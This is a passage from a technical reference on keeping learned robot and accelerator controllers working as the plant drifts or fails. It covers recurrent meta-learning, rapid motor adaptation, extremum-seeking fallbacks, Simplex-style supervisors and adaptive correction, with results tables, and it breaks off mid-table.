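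A policy without memory may therefore do well on randomized plants, but this would not show that inference is unnecessary elsewhere. Smirnov and colleagues measured prediction under random actions, not control, so a trained policy could give different figures. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a 2026 survey, lists tests that are harder to pass by a shortcut. One of them changes the dynamics but keeps the reward the same, which the survey uses to rule out copying earlier successful actions.

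### Recurrent policies

The most direct method is to train a policy with memory and let it learn what to remember. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal values from one step to the next. Its inputs include the latest state, action and reward. Training consists of many trials, each with several episodes on a newly drawn task. The network keeps its internal values across the episodes of a trial and clears them before the next trial.

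The training objective is the total reward over a whole trial, so the controller benefits from using early steps to identify the current task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights slowly over many trials. During deployment, the weights are fixed and only the network's internal values change. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these two processes as slow learning and fast adaptation within one network.

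Duan and colleagues tested this on slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 times on average. The Gittins index, a near-optimal rule that statisticians designed for this problem, won 82.8 times, and random choice won 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the Gittins index 464. The same network matched the Gittins index after training on recordings of the index's choices, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not the size of the memory.

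Each task stayed fixed throughout its trial, so training did not reward the network for discarding outdated evidence. A recurrent policy for a drifting plant needs training trials in which the plant changes partway through.

The network can be very small. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four propellers), then trained one recurrent network to imitate all of these policies. It has 2,084 weights and adapts to unfamiliar quadrotors within milliseconds.

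### Rapid motor adaptation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), short for rapid motor adaptation, splits the task between two networks to keep a four-legged robot walking as its load and the ground change. The first stage of training takes place in a simulator, where the true context is available as 17 numbers, including the load, its position, the friction and the strength of each motor. An encoder compresses these to eight numbers, which the base policy receives along with the robot's state and previous command. The encoder and policy train together for 1.2 billion steps.

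The real robot cannot measure the 17 numbers, so in the second stage an adaptation module learns to estimate the eight compressed values from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. This is supervised learning, because the simulator supplies the correct values. The simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates during data collection. Otherwise the data would contain only good walking, and the module would not learn to handle the stumbles that follow a wrong estimate. After deployment, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the base policy issues 100 commands a second.

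If a heavier load and a weaker motor require the same correction, the encoder can give them the same code, so the eight values do not have to identify every physical cause. This avoids part of the ambiguity in the scalar example, but it does not help when two indistinguishable plants need different commands.

Kumar and colleagues ran the policy on a Unitree A1, a robot weighing about 12 kilograms, without further training. The table lists the policy's success rates.

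| Test on the real robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Uneven foam; memory-foam mattress | 100% |
| Step down of 15 cm | 80% |
| Oily plastic sheet, with plastic-wrapped feet | 90% |
| Sand, mud and tall vegetation | 100% |
| Stairs down a hiking trail | 70% |
| Piles of cement and pebbles | 80% |

The simulator had no stairs, sinking ground or vegetation. On the oily sheet, some of the module's eight values changed as the robot began to slip, and the robot then recovered a regular gait with higher torques. The values stayed changed while the floor remained slippery.

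The researchers also loaded the robot with increasing weights. Training loads went up to 6 kilograms, but the robot carried up to 12 with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kilograms. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag and eventually fell as the load increased.

These are strong results for a policy trained only in simulation, but the samples are small. The indoor comparisons used five trials each, or two when a method failed badly. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 28 to 99 per cent. The researchers ran no comparison controllers outdoors and did not test a domain-randomized policy on the real robot. A policy with its adaptation module switched off is a weaker substitute for a domain-randomized one, as they showed in simulations where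 the load, friction and motor strength changed about once a second.

| Controller in simulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true context | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Policy with estimates of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |

Inferring the context closed most of the gap between domain randomization and a controller given the true context. Motor strength varied by only 10 per cent in training and by up to 22 per cent in the tests, so the study provides little evidence about badly worn motors.

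Later work covers larger changes to the robot itself. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, estimate physical quantities directly, including the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk. In simulation, their module identified a sudden change within 0.4 seconds. A real Unitree Go2 kept walking with a fully locked leg or a 5-kilogram load, where policies without adaptation failed. The training had included both kinds of change. In simulation, the method did much better than a single network that turned recent history directly into commands. *MAVEN* (2026) reports a similar result in flight. One policy flew a quadrotor round the same course at 330, 440 and 550 grams, as the researchers attached magnets without landing it.

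A longer history gives the module more evidence, but data from before a change take longer to drop out of it. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved as the history grew to about 50 steps, then levelled off or declined. They chose 20 steps as a compromise. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) found that, for a robot that kept walking after a knee motor lost power, adding one past observation gave most of the benefit and adding up to five more helped little.

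Some contexts are hard to infer from any reasonable history. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) therefore trains the base policy further on the module's estimates, so that it learns to walk despite their errors. According to Benad and colleagues, inference is hardest when the contexts differ only mildly, whereas a reversed actuator can be identified within a few steps. But many encoders describe the context with a single bell-shaped distribution, which represents a reversal poorly. If the actuator strength b is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the distribution is centred on 0, which is not the strength of either plant.

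### Predicting the next context

Rapid motor adaptation responds only after a change has affected the robot. If the drift follows a pattern, a program can forecast the context instead. Xie and colleagues assume that the hidden parameters z stay fixed during an episode and change between episodes according to an unknown rule p(z′ | z). After each episode, an encoder summarises the recording as a value of z. A recurrent network predicts the next value, and the policy uses that prediction throughout the next episode.

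Xie and colleagues tested the method, called LILAC, on a simulated cheetah with changing winds and target speeds, a small four-legged robot with changing mass, an arm with a moving target, and a navigation task. In all four, it achieved higher and steadier returns than methods that did not model the change between episodes. On the arm task, the target moved around a circle by 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, and its speed made little difference to LILAC's performance.

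A target moving in a circle is easy to forecast, and its motion changes the goal rather than the dynamics. LILAC also kept training its networks during the tests, so the results do not show how well forecasting works with frozen weights. Because LILAC keeps one prediction for the whole episode, it cannot respond to a change partway through.

*An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) addresses sudden changes within an episode. Its method, SeCBAD, assumes that the context stays fixed for a random time and then jumps to an unrelated value. Evidence from before the jump then biases any estimate of the current context that uses it.

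SeCBAD therefore estimates how long ago the last change happened, using the same kind of run-length calculation as Adams and MacKay. A learned model supplies the likelihood of each new state and reward. For each possible run length g, an encoder computes a belief q(c | last g steps), and the overall belief is the weighted average

b(c) = Σ p(g)·q(c | last g steps).

Using just the most probable g lowered performance only slightly. The policy takes the belief about g and the state as input, and none of the networks are updated during deployment.

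On five simulated running tasks, SeCBAD did better than a recurrent policy and methods that assume either one context per episode or a context that can change at every step. The simpler methods did fairly well when a single step revealed the context, but fell behind when inference took several steps. In all five tasks the context was a goal, such as a running direction. In a sixth test, which is closer to changing dynamics, the policy set the bitrate of a video call while the network connection's capacity jumped between levels. SeCBAD did almost as well there as a policy that received the true capacity.

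### Changes that training did not include

The encoder learns from training examples which histories go with which contexts, and the policy learns how to act in each context. If a new kind of damage produces histories unlike any in training, the encoder still outputs a value, but training does not ensure that it is correct. Even a correct value is useless if the policy never learned the behaviour that the damage requires, because a controller with frozen weights cannot learn it after deployment.

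*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (Xing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar changes on a real quadrotor flying a figure of eight. The quadrotor's encoder had learned from real flights in various winds. When the wind switched to a familiar direction, the quadrotor regained its earlier accuracy in about one second through inference alone. When the researchers cut a propeller, inference was not enough. The tracking error started at 52 centimetres, fell to 24 after two rounds of further training on new flight data, and eventually reached 12.

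A policy can sometimes adapt to changes outside the exact range of values used in training. The A1 carried twice its largest training load. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a policy with a long memory that controls many different robot bodies. The policy learned to walk on three legs when a knee locked, although its training had included no three-legged robots. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it took tens of seconds to begin walking on its knees. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) reports that a history-based policy trained on several amputations moved a real robot further than the original policy did after three amputations not included in that training.

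In these successes, the useful response was probably close to something the network had already learned, such as balancing a differently shaped body. *LocoFormer* offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, so testing is the only reliable way for an operator to tell which unfamiliar faults a policy can handle.

### Comparison with retraining

Xing and colleagues also measured how long retraining takes when a familiar wind returns. Their baseline, *Learning on the Fly* (2025), fits a correction to a physics model during flight and retrains the policy on the corrected model. It took about five seconds to recover, compared with one second for inference. Part of that gap arises because the baseline normally updates its policy only every five seconds. The baseline has the advantage of not requiring earlier exposure to the wind.

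Dai and colleagues compared more methods on TRON 1, a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms with point-like feet. They tested a 15-kilogram load and a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. One domain-randomized policy was trained on loads up to 3 kilograms and friction down to 0.4, so both tests lay outside its range. Another domain-randomized policy and the version of RMA were trained on loads up to 20 kilograms and friction down to 0.05. For each condition, there were also two specific policies, one trained in a simulator with a fitted load and friction coefficient and the other retrained in a learned dynamics model. The table shows the percentage of ten-second segments that each policy completed in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

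| Controller | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, narrow range | 3 | 54 |
| Domain randomization, wide range | 0 | 0 |
| RMA, wide range | 70 | 95 |
| Fitted physical parameters | 96 | 0 |
| Retraining in a learned model | 97 | 99 |

The policy trained on the wide range scored zeros because it stayed stable by crouching and walking on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure. RMA had the same training range but walked upright, so knowing something about the context removed much of the excess caution. Under the load, the retrained policy had a speed error of 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.44 for RMA, and used a third less power. RMA's success rate under the load varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

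The policy with fitted parameters failed on the slippery floor because the fit gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25. The learned model used the same recordings and avoided this error, since it did not have to express the change as a load and a friction value.

Retraining needed about 30 minutes of data from 20 different policies under each new condition, while RMA needed half a second. On the real robot, the original narrow-range policy failed in every trial. After retraining, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled floor. Dai and colleagues did not run RMA on the real robot, so the size of any disadvantage there is unknown.

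Training across many plants can also make later retraining faster. In *Towards Few-Shot Reinforcement Learning in Particle Accelerator Control*, Hirlaender, Lamminger and colleagues searched for initial weights that could be adapted to any of a range of plants in a few updates. They used simulations of CERN's AWAKE electron line with magnet strengths varied by up to 25 per cent. On six test versions of the line, these weights adapted faster and more steadily than weights trained on the standard version alone. Unlike RL², this method changes the weights for each new plant.

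### A degrading foil at CERN

A suitable sensor can make much of this inference unnecessary. In *Online Reinforcement Learning for Stripper Foil Aging Compensation*, Rodriguez Mateos, Argyropoulos and colleagues built a controller for the Low Energy Ion Ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Lead ions leaving a linear accelerator pass through a thin carbon foil, which strips off electrons, before the ring collects them. The beam gradually damages the foil, which shifts the ions' momentum by about 0.06 parts per thousand a day, so the ring captures fewer of them. In extreme cases the stored beam falls by more than half, and technicians have to replace the foil about every two weeks.

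The main measurement is the momentum spectrum of the circulating ions over time, which an autoencoder compresses to nine numbers. These numbers reflect both the foil's effect and that of electron cooling, which narrows the momentum spread, so foils of different ages can produce similar numbers. The policy therefore also receives two numbers from monitors that time the ions before they enter the ring. One of these tracks the beam's mean energy and therefore the foil's age, giving the policy a nearly direct measurement of the context.

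The policy adjusts nine settings after each 3.6-second machine cycle: three phases of the radio-frequency cavities, two voltages of the electron cooler, and four values that steer the beam through the cooler. The reward is the injection efficiency, which is the ion intensity in the ring divided by the total intensity of the eight incoming pulses. This division keeps fluctuations in the ion source from dominating the reward.

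The researchers tested the controller on the real machine during the 2025 lead-ion run. They trained one version there from scratch with soft actor-critic, and pretrained another on a model fitted to past data before training it on the machine. Both started from deliberately poor settings with an efficiency of about 0.03. The pretrained version exceeded 0.20 within about 500 cycles, while the other took about 1,500. Both then settled between 0.20 and 0.30, with the pretrained version at the upper end. In later tests from random settings, the pretrained version usually reached the operational target of 0.25 to 0.30 in fewer than ten cycles, or 36 seconds.

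The reported tests measure recovery from bad settings, which is only part of compensating for a foil that ages over two weeks. A direct test would run the controller for a foil's whole life and compare the stored beam with that under manual tuning. Rodriguez Mateos and colleagues say that longer trials are needed, and that fine-tuning on the machine takes too long for routine use in a tightly scheduled physics run. The controller's weights also kept changing during deployment, so the experiment does not show how well a frozen policy would use the foil measurement.

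## Handing control to an adaptive fallback controller

A policy that infers hidden changes can still meet a fault unlike any in its training, and retraining may take minutes or hours while the machine performs badly. Another remedy is to leave the policy frozen and let a second controller take over when the policy becomes unreliable. Saxena and colleagues write the command at each step as

u = β·u(policy) + (1 − β)·u(fallback),

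where β is either 1 or 0. A rule called the supervisor sets β from the latest measurements. Because β has only two values, the plant always receives the command of one controller, never a blend.

The fallback controller has to work on the changed plant, which the operator may know very little about. A conventional controller tuned to the original plant could fail for the same reasons as the policy. Saxena and colleagues therefore use bounded extremum seeking, an adaptive method that works without a model of the plant and without knowing which direction a command moves it.

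In an accelerator, it can be hard to know which way a control input will move the output. Scheinker (2021) explains in *Adaptive Machine Learning for Time-Varying Systems* that a magnet's effect on beam loss depends on the incoming beam and on every magnet upstream, so lowering its current may reduce losses one day and increase them another. A classic adaptive controller for the plant dx/dt = ax + bu adjusts its own gain, but it works only if the sign of b is known and never changes. Even a very small unmodelled disturbance can destabilise the controller.

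### How bounded extremum seeking works

Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = b·u with b unknown, and the aim is to minimise a measured objective J(x), such as beam loss. The command is

u = √(αω)·cos(ωt + kJ(x)),

where ω is the frequency, α sets the size of the oscillation and k is the feedback gain. The command oscillates all the time, and the measured objective shifts its phase. A short calculation shows why this moves x in the right direction.

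1. Let x̄ be the slowly changing average of x, and let φ = ωt + kJ(x̄). Integrating b√(αω)·cos φ over time gives a small wobble around x̄ of b√(α/ω)·sin φ.
2. The wobble changes the measured objective by about J′(x̄)·b√(α/ω)·sin φ, where J′ is the slope of J.
3. This change, multiplied by k, shifts the phase of the command. For a small shift δ, cos(φ + δ) is close to cos φ − δ·sin φ, so dx/dt ≈ b√(αω)·cos φ − kαb²J′(x̄)·sin²φ.
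4. Over a full cycle, cos φ averages to zero and sin²φ to one half, which leaves

dx̄/dt = −(kα/2)·b²·J′(x̄).

On average, then, x moves downhill on J. The gain b enters once through the wobble and again through the plant's response to the shifted command, so the average motion depends on b², which stays the same when the actuator reverses. This is why the method could hold the earlier sign-changing plant at its target while the learned policy diverged. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) derives the same squared gain for a wider class of plants.

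The drawback of the b² factor is that an actuator at half strength makes the descent four times slower, and one at a tenth of its strength makes it a hundred times slower. If the plant is unstable, with dx/dt = ax + bu and J = x², the average follows dx̄/dt = (a − kαb²)·x̄. The method then stabilises the plant only while kαb² exceeds a, so it can fail if the actuator is badly worn.

### Oscillation, slow convergence and local optima

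The oscillation never stops, even at the best setting. With α = 1, b = 1 and ω = 100, the command swings between −10 and 10, and x oscillates by 0.1. Raising ω to 400 halves the oscillation in x but doubles the swing in the command.

In accelerator tuning, the formula for u sets the rate at which a magnet's strength changes. Because a cosine never exceeds 1, this rate cannot exceed √(αω) however noisy the measurement is, which explains the word "bounded". The limit is useful on a machine where a sudden change can do damage. *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* (Williams, Scheinker and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Los Alamos beam carries up to 800 kilowatts, about 80 times the power of a typical welding torch, and can burn through the beam pipe instantly.

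The averaging result holds only for a sufficiently high frequency. The general theorem that Saxena and colleagues cite guarantees that such a frequency exists but does not give its value. *Extremum Seeking for Linear Time-Varying Systems with Unknown Control Directions* (2024) derives numerical bounds for linear plants and also covers disturbed measurements and delayed commands. The frequency must also be high relative to the plant's drift, but each oscillation must span many control steps. At 50 steps a second and 20 steps per oscillation, a controller completes 2.5 oscillations a second. If it needs ten oscillations to make useful progress, it cannot follow a plant that changes substantially within four seconds.

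When the controller tunes several parameters, it oscillates each at its own frequency so that the effects of the others average out. Separating two frequencies that differ by Δ takes a time of about 2π/Δ. Twenty frequencies spread evenly between ω and 2ω are about ω/20 apart, so separating neighbours takes around 20 oscillations instead of one. *Multivariable Newton-Based Extremum Seeking with Bounded Update Rates* (2026) proves for one design that, at high enough frequencies, the parameters settle into a stable oscillation at a distance of order 1/ω from the averaged equilibrium.

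Extremum seeking also follows only the local slope. Scheinker notes that it can stop at a local optimum or converge very slowly from a distant starting point. A trained policy can help with both problems by supplying a good starting point.

Williams and colleagues tested a related method on the Los Alamos accelerator, which needs weeks of tuning every year and hundreds more hours during operation. Their version estimates the slopes explicitly and also measures a safety quantity, the beam current. It helped restore safe operation by adjusting three steering magnets in the low-energy section. The method's safety guarantee allows small violations of the limit, so they suggest setting the limit with a margin and keeping a separate shutdown system. The test is good evidence that extremum seeking can work on real accelerator hardware, but it involved few parameters and no learned policy.

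### The Los Alamos beamline experiment

Saxena and colleagues combined the two controllers in their simulation of the same low-energy section. They trained the policy in three stages because some combinations of magnet settings made the simulator fail. The policy first learned to adjust the 22 magnets in seven groups, one group at a time, and then all of them together. In the last stage, the researchers varied the width and slope of the incoming beam. They kept the magnets' positions fixed throughout training.

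The reward described earlier is 1/(1 + P), where P is the total penalty for a badly shaped beam. A fall in reward from 0.8 to 0.6 therefore means the penalty has risen from 0.25 to 0.67.

The test lasted 500 steps. An outside signal made the strengths of the first and tenth magnets swing, and the controllers could adjust only the other 20. From step 100, these swings grew from 0.25 towards 0.75 teslas per metre, around settings of 1.21 and 3.5. Meanwhile, the tenth magnet moved by up to 150 millimetres and back, following the schedule given at the start of this reference.

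The fallback changed each magnet by a small bounded amount per step, using the reward as its objective. It started from the settings the policy recommended (a "warm start"). The supervisor calculated the beam's average width along the line in each direction and compared it with 17.8 millimetres, which is 70 per cent of the allowed 25.4-millimetre radius.

The policy alone held a reward of about 0.8 until around step 160, when the magnet had moved by roughly 100 millimetres. Its reward then fell as the displacement and the swings grew. The combined controller's reward stayed well above 0.6 while the magnet was furthest out and as it returned. As the displacement shrank towards 100 millimetres, the policy recovered and the supervisor gave control back to it. Extremum seeking with a warm start had better transients than extremum seeking alone, and the combined controller had the highest and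 steadiest reward of the four.

This is encouraging evidence that a policy and a fallback can complement each other, but it comes from one drift schedule, and Saxena and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs.

### Weaknesses in the beamline design

The policy had learned to command all 22 magnets but could command only 20 in the test. This loss cannot explain the whole decline, because the policy still earned about 0.8 before the tenth magnet moved. But it may have made the decline worse, since the two missing magnets might have helped compensate for the displacement. Moving the tenth magnet while the policy controls all 22, or training another policy to command only 20, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the drift.

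The supervisor also relies on information that a real machine might not provide. It calculates the beam's width along the line from the beam equations, which in the simulation include the magnet's current position. Williams and colleagues describe a shortage of measuring instruments in the real low-energy section. A supervisor there whose model had the magnet in its old position could calculate an acceptable beam while the real one was hitting the pipe. The policy and the latent-distance detector described earlier need the same beam profile. Extremum seeking needs only one number, such as the measured beam current, so it would be the easiest part to transfer to a real machine.

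The printed switching rule is also ambiguous. It keeps the policy in control if the average horizontal "or" vertical beam width is below the threshold. According to the accompanying text, the fallback takes over when either width gets too large, which implies that both must be below the threshold for the policy to stay. If the beam averages 20 millimetres horizontally and 8 vertically, the printed rule keeps the policy in control, but the rule in the text switches to the fallback. This case is realistic because a magnet that focuses the beam in one direction spreads it in the other.

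Both versions can miss a local bulge because they use averages along the line. For example, a beam that is 10 millimetres wide over nine tenths of the line and 30 millimetres wide over the rest has an average width of 12 millimetres. That is well below the threshold, even though the wide part exceeds the allowed radius. A supervisor that used the largest width would detect the bulge.

Returning control to the policy can also cause a jump in magnet settings. Extremum seeking changes each magnet's setting gradually from its present value, but the policy's command is an offset from the original setting. When the policy resumes control, a setting can therefore move in one step from the value the fallback had reached to a quite different one. The warm start smooths only the switch to the fallback, and the rate limit applies only while the fallback is acting.

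### Pushing blocks across a table

In their block-pushing experiment, Saxena and colleagues gave the policy control until the simulated arm touched the block, then switched to extremum seeking. The policy had trained on stationary targets, but in this test the target moved in a circle. The policy alone began to push, lost effective contact and left the block away from the target. Extremum seeking alone eventually managed to push the block, but took a long, exploratory route. The combined controller reached the moving target faster and more directly.

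In this task, the supervisor switches to extremum seeking when the arm touches the block, whether or not the dynamics have drifted. The arrangement is therefore more a division of labour than a fallback. It works because the two parts of the task suit different methods. Before contact, small arm movements don't change the distance from block to target, so extremum seeking gets little information from the objective.

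The first experiment changed only the goal. *Planning for Change* (Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker, 2026) also changed the physics by dividing the table into three patches with friction coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, while the policy had trained only on 1.0. With a stationary target near the far end of the table, the policy pushed well at first but lost the block on the roughest patch. Extremum seeking alone pushed the block off the table. The combined controller brought the block to the target.

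When the target moved around a circle with a 5-centimetre radius on the same table, the policy failed almost at once, while the combined controller kept the block close to the target. In a third test, the arm had to carry a block along a circling path that slowly changed height. The policy could pick up the block but not follow the path, whereas extremum seeking followed it much more closely. The researchers show example trajectories rather than success rates, so the size and reliability of the improvement remain uncertain.

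They also derive a limit on how long the pushing phase takes. If the block starts at distance d from the target, the average path reaches the target within

T = d / (kα/2 − M − v),

where M bounds the effect of friction and v bounds the target's speed. With d = 0.3 metres, kα/2 = 0.3, M = 0.1 and v = 0.05 metres per second, the limit is 2 seconds. Doubling M raises it to 6 seconds, and at M = 0.25 the formula no longer guarantees arrival.

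The proof assumes the command moves the block directly in any direction. A closed gripper can push a block but cannot pull it back, and it can lose contact. The formula therefore does not cover the failure that stopped the policy. The supervisor in this version never returns control to the policy after first contact, so the arm could not use the policy to find the block again. Saxena and colleagues leave repeated switching to future work.

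### Simplex and certified switching

Extremum seeking makes few assumptions about the plant, but the beamline supervisor has no proof that it switches in time. The Simplex architecture is built around such a proof. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler one that designers have proved safe within a "recoverable" region of states, and the supervisor has to switch before the plant leaves that region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose fallback is to brake. At speed v with maximum braking a, the rover needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the fallback is safe only if it takes over while the rover is still more than 2 metres from any obstacle.

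Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule automatically from a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in unsafe states. While the fallback is in control, the plant can never move from a state with positive h to one with negative h. At each step, the supervisor predicts the value of h one step after the policy's proposed command and subtracts λ, a bound on the prediction error. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state is too close to the limits within which the bound holds.

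The researchers applied this to a simulated local power grid, where the controller had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3 per cent of 480 volts. To test the timing, they used a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. The supervisor switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the switch came only about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

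They also searched for inputs that would make the trained policy fail, and found between five and eight in 100,000 starting states for each of three grid layouts. When the policy ran alone, it broke the voltage limit in all these cases, and the supervisor prevented every violation. The policy was still useful in ordinary operation. On the simplest layout, it settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the fallback.

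While the fallback is in control, the program retrains the policy with a large penalty for any command that would trigger a switch. After retraining on the harmful inputs, the policy could handle all of them if the fallback had kept control long enough each time. The settling time also improved slightly, to 60.4 milliseconds. But the researchers tested the retrained policies on the same harmful inputs, so the result gives little evidence of how they would handle new ones.

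How the program learns from unsafe commands can also affect whether it keeps issuing them. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training under a fallback's protection. In the first, the program replaced each unsafe command with the fallback's command and learned only from the replacement. In the second, it recorded the unsafe command with a penalty and ended the run safely. Policies trained the first way issued an unsafe command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while policies trained the second way issued none.

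The certificate depends on an accurate model of the plant. Damare and colleagues derived h and λ using equations for the grid, and a worn or rebuilt plant may no longer follow its original equations. Simplex mainly protects a known plant from an unreliable controller, whereas drift makes the plant itself uncertain. Damare and colleagues disconnected generators during some runs, but the policy held the voltage by itself, so those runs did not test the fallback on a changed grid.

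A designer may also be unable to prove in advance that a capable fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, and proves that the resulting system is safe even though both controllers can issue unsafe commands.

### Correcting the policy's commands

A third design avoids switching. Guha and Annaswamy (2021), in *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL*, run the frozen policy on a simulated copy of the original plant, called the reference model. A fast adaptive controller then adjusts the commands so that the real plant follows the simulated one, a method known as model reference adaptive control (MRAC).

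In the simplest case, the actuator's strength has changed by an unknown factor λ. The inner controller compensates by multiplying the command by k̂, an estimate of 1/λ. If the actuator falls to half strength, k̂ should rise from 1 to 2. k̂ changes at a rate proportional to the command times the tracking error, a weighted difference between the real and simulated states. Similar terms correct for other changed parameters.

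Guha and Annaswamy prove that the tracking error tends to zero if the policy works on the reference model, the form of the plant's equations is known and λ is positive. If the actuator reverses, the same rule changes k̂ in the wrong direction. Extremum seeking suits that fault better, but this method uses more of what the designer knows about the plant.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to land on a moving platform. With no change to the quadrotor, the policy succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts. When mass, arm length and moments of inertia differed by up to 25 per cent, the policy succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts alone and 82 per cent with the adaptive controller. A domain-randomized policy trained on the same range reached 74 per cent. Successful landings took 3.5 seconds on average with adaptation, compared with 7.5 and 8.9 seconds for the other two.

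The next table shows success rates after one propeller suddenly lost part of its thrust.

| Thrust lost | Policy alone | With adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 95% |
| 25% | 28% | 81% |
| 50% | 4% | 47% |
| 75% | 0% | 11% |

Adaptation helped at every level, but most landings still failed once half the thrust was gone. Restoring the original response at 75 per cent loss would require four times the command to that propeller, which a real motor might not be able to deliver. The proof sets no limit on commands. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) includes a test of a later version of the method with commands limited to 10 newtons in either direction. Neither set of results shows how much of the remaining loss in performance is unavoidable.

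An inner controller also cannot cancel disturbances that act outside the channels its commands act through. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021) adds a different adaptive correction to a quadrotor's policy and tests it with weakened propellers, altered mass and wind. The control law does not compensate for some of the wind's disturbances because they fall outside those channels.

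### When to hand control back

Many Simplex designs never return control to the policy, which avoids having to decide when to switch back but gives up the policy's better performance. If the supervisor returns control too readily, the controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Switching can make a plant unstable even if each controller would keep it stable by itself.

The worked example with a weak actuator shows how chattering starts. With the actuator at a tenth of its original strength, the error grows by 1 per cent a step under the policy. Suppose a fallback reduces the error by 10 per cent a step, and the supervisor uses the fallback whenever the error exceeds 1. One step of the fallback brings the error down to about 0.9, the policy lets it grow back over the next 11 steps or so, and the cycle repeats. The error never gets much below 0.9, although the fallback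 alone would bring it towards zero.

A common remedy is a second, stricter threshold for returning control. The web-request safeguard described earlier likewise used separate limits for taking and returning control. If the policy resumes only when the error is below 0.1, the fallback acts for about 22 steps and the policy for about 230. Switching becomes much rarer, but the policy still fails each time it resumes, because the plant has not been repaired and the policy has not been retrained.

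The beamline supervisor checks a single threshold at every step. Saxena and colleagues do not report how often the supervisor switched controllers. Rapid switching would especially harm extremum seeking, which makes progress only on average over complete oscillations. If the policy regains control after a fraction of an oscillation, the direction of the change to the magnet settings depends mostly on the phase at that moment.

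A minimum time in the fallback, or dwell time, prevents this. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) set a dwell time for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They simulated their fallback, a simple path-following rule, about 1.19 million times. The longest recovery from any state in the region they accepted as safe took 12.45 seconds, so they used that as the dwell time. The table shows results on a simulated square-cornered track, with 30 runs per controller. The researchers stopped one policy's training early to make it unsafe.

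| Controller | Largest deviation from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained policy with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained policy alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained policy with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

The supervisor kept both policies within the limit, but using a policy had almost no benefit on this track, because the fallback alone was just as fast and stayed closer to the path. At about 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels about 6 metres during one dwell time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. On a smoothly curving track, the trained policy rarely if ever needed the fallback, and the combined controller was 9 per cent faster than the fallback alone.

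The 0.936-metre deviation also exceeded the worst case predicted by the simulations, 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns missing from the simulated paths. A region estimated from simulations can therefore be too large even when the robot has not changed.

Other rules depend on a prediction of whether the policy would soon trigger another switch. Phan and colleagues simulate the policy for a number of steps and return control only if it stays within the safe region throughout. Damare and colleagues return control when h, at its present rate of change, would stay positive for at least m steps. In the simplest grid layout, the fallback kept control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 steps with m at 2, 3 and 4, respectively. The larger values also left more time for retraining, and the retrained policies handled every harmful input only when m was 3 or 4.

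These rules suit a brief mistake by the policy on a plant that still matches the model. After lasting drift, the policy can perform well in simulation on the old model but fail on the real plant. A calm state is weak evidence too, because the fallback may be keeping it calm. The operator needs evidence about the plant itself, such as a repaired magnet, a dynamics model refitted to recent data or a short supervised trial of the policy.

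## When recovery fails

A fallback controller can keep a machine safe after a fault, but the machine may never regain its earlier performance, whatever remedy the operator tries. This failure has four possible causes. The changed plant may be unable to do the task under any controller. The task may still be possible, but the learner may run out of time or data before it finds a good policy. The plant may change so fast that what the learner finds is out of date before the controller can use it. Or the data may contain no sign of what has changed.

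The four causes call for different responses, and the table gives two tests that help to tell them apart.

| Cause | Does more training help? | Does knowing the current dynamics help? | What would help |
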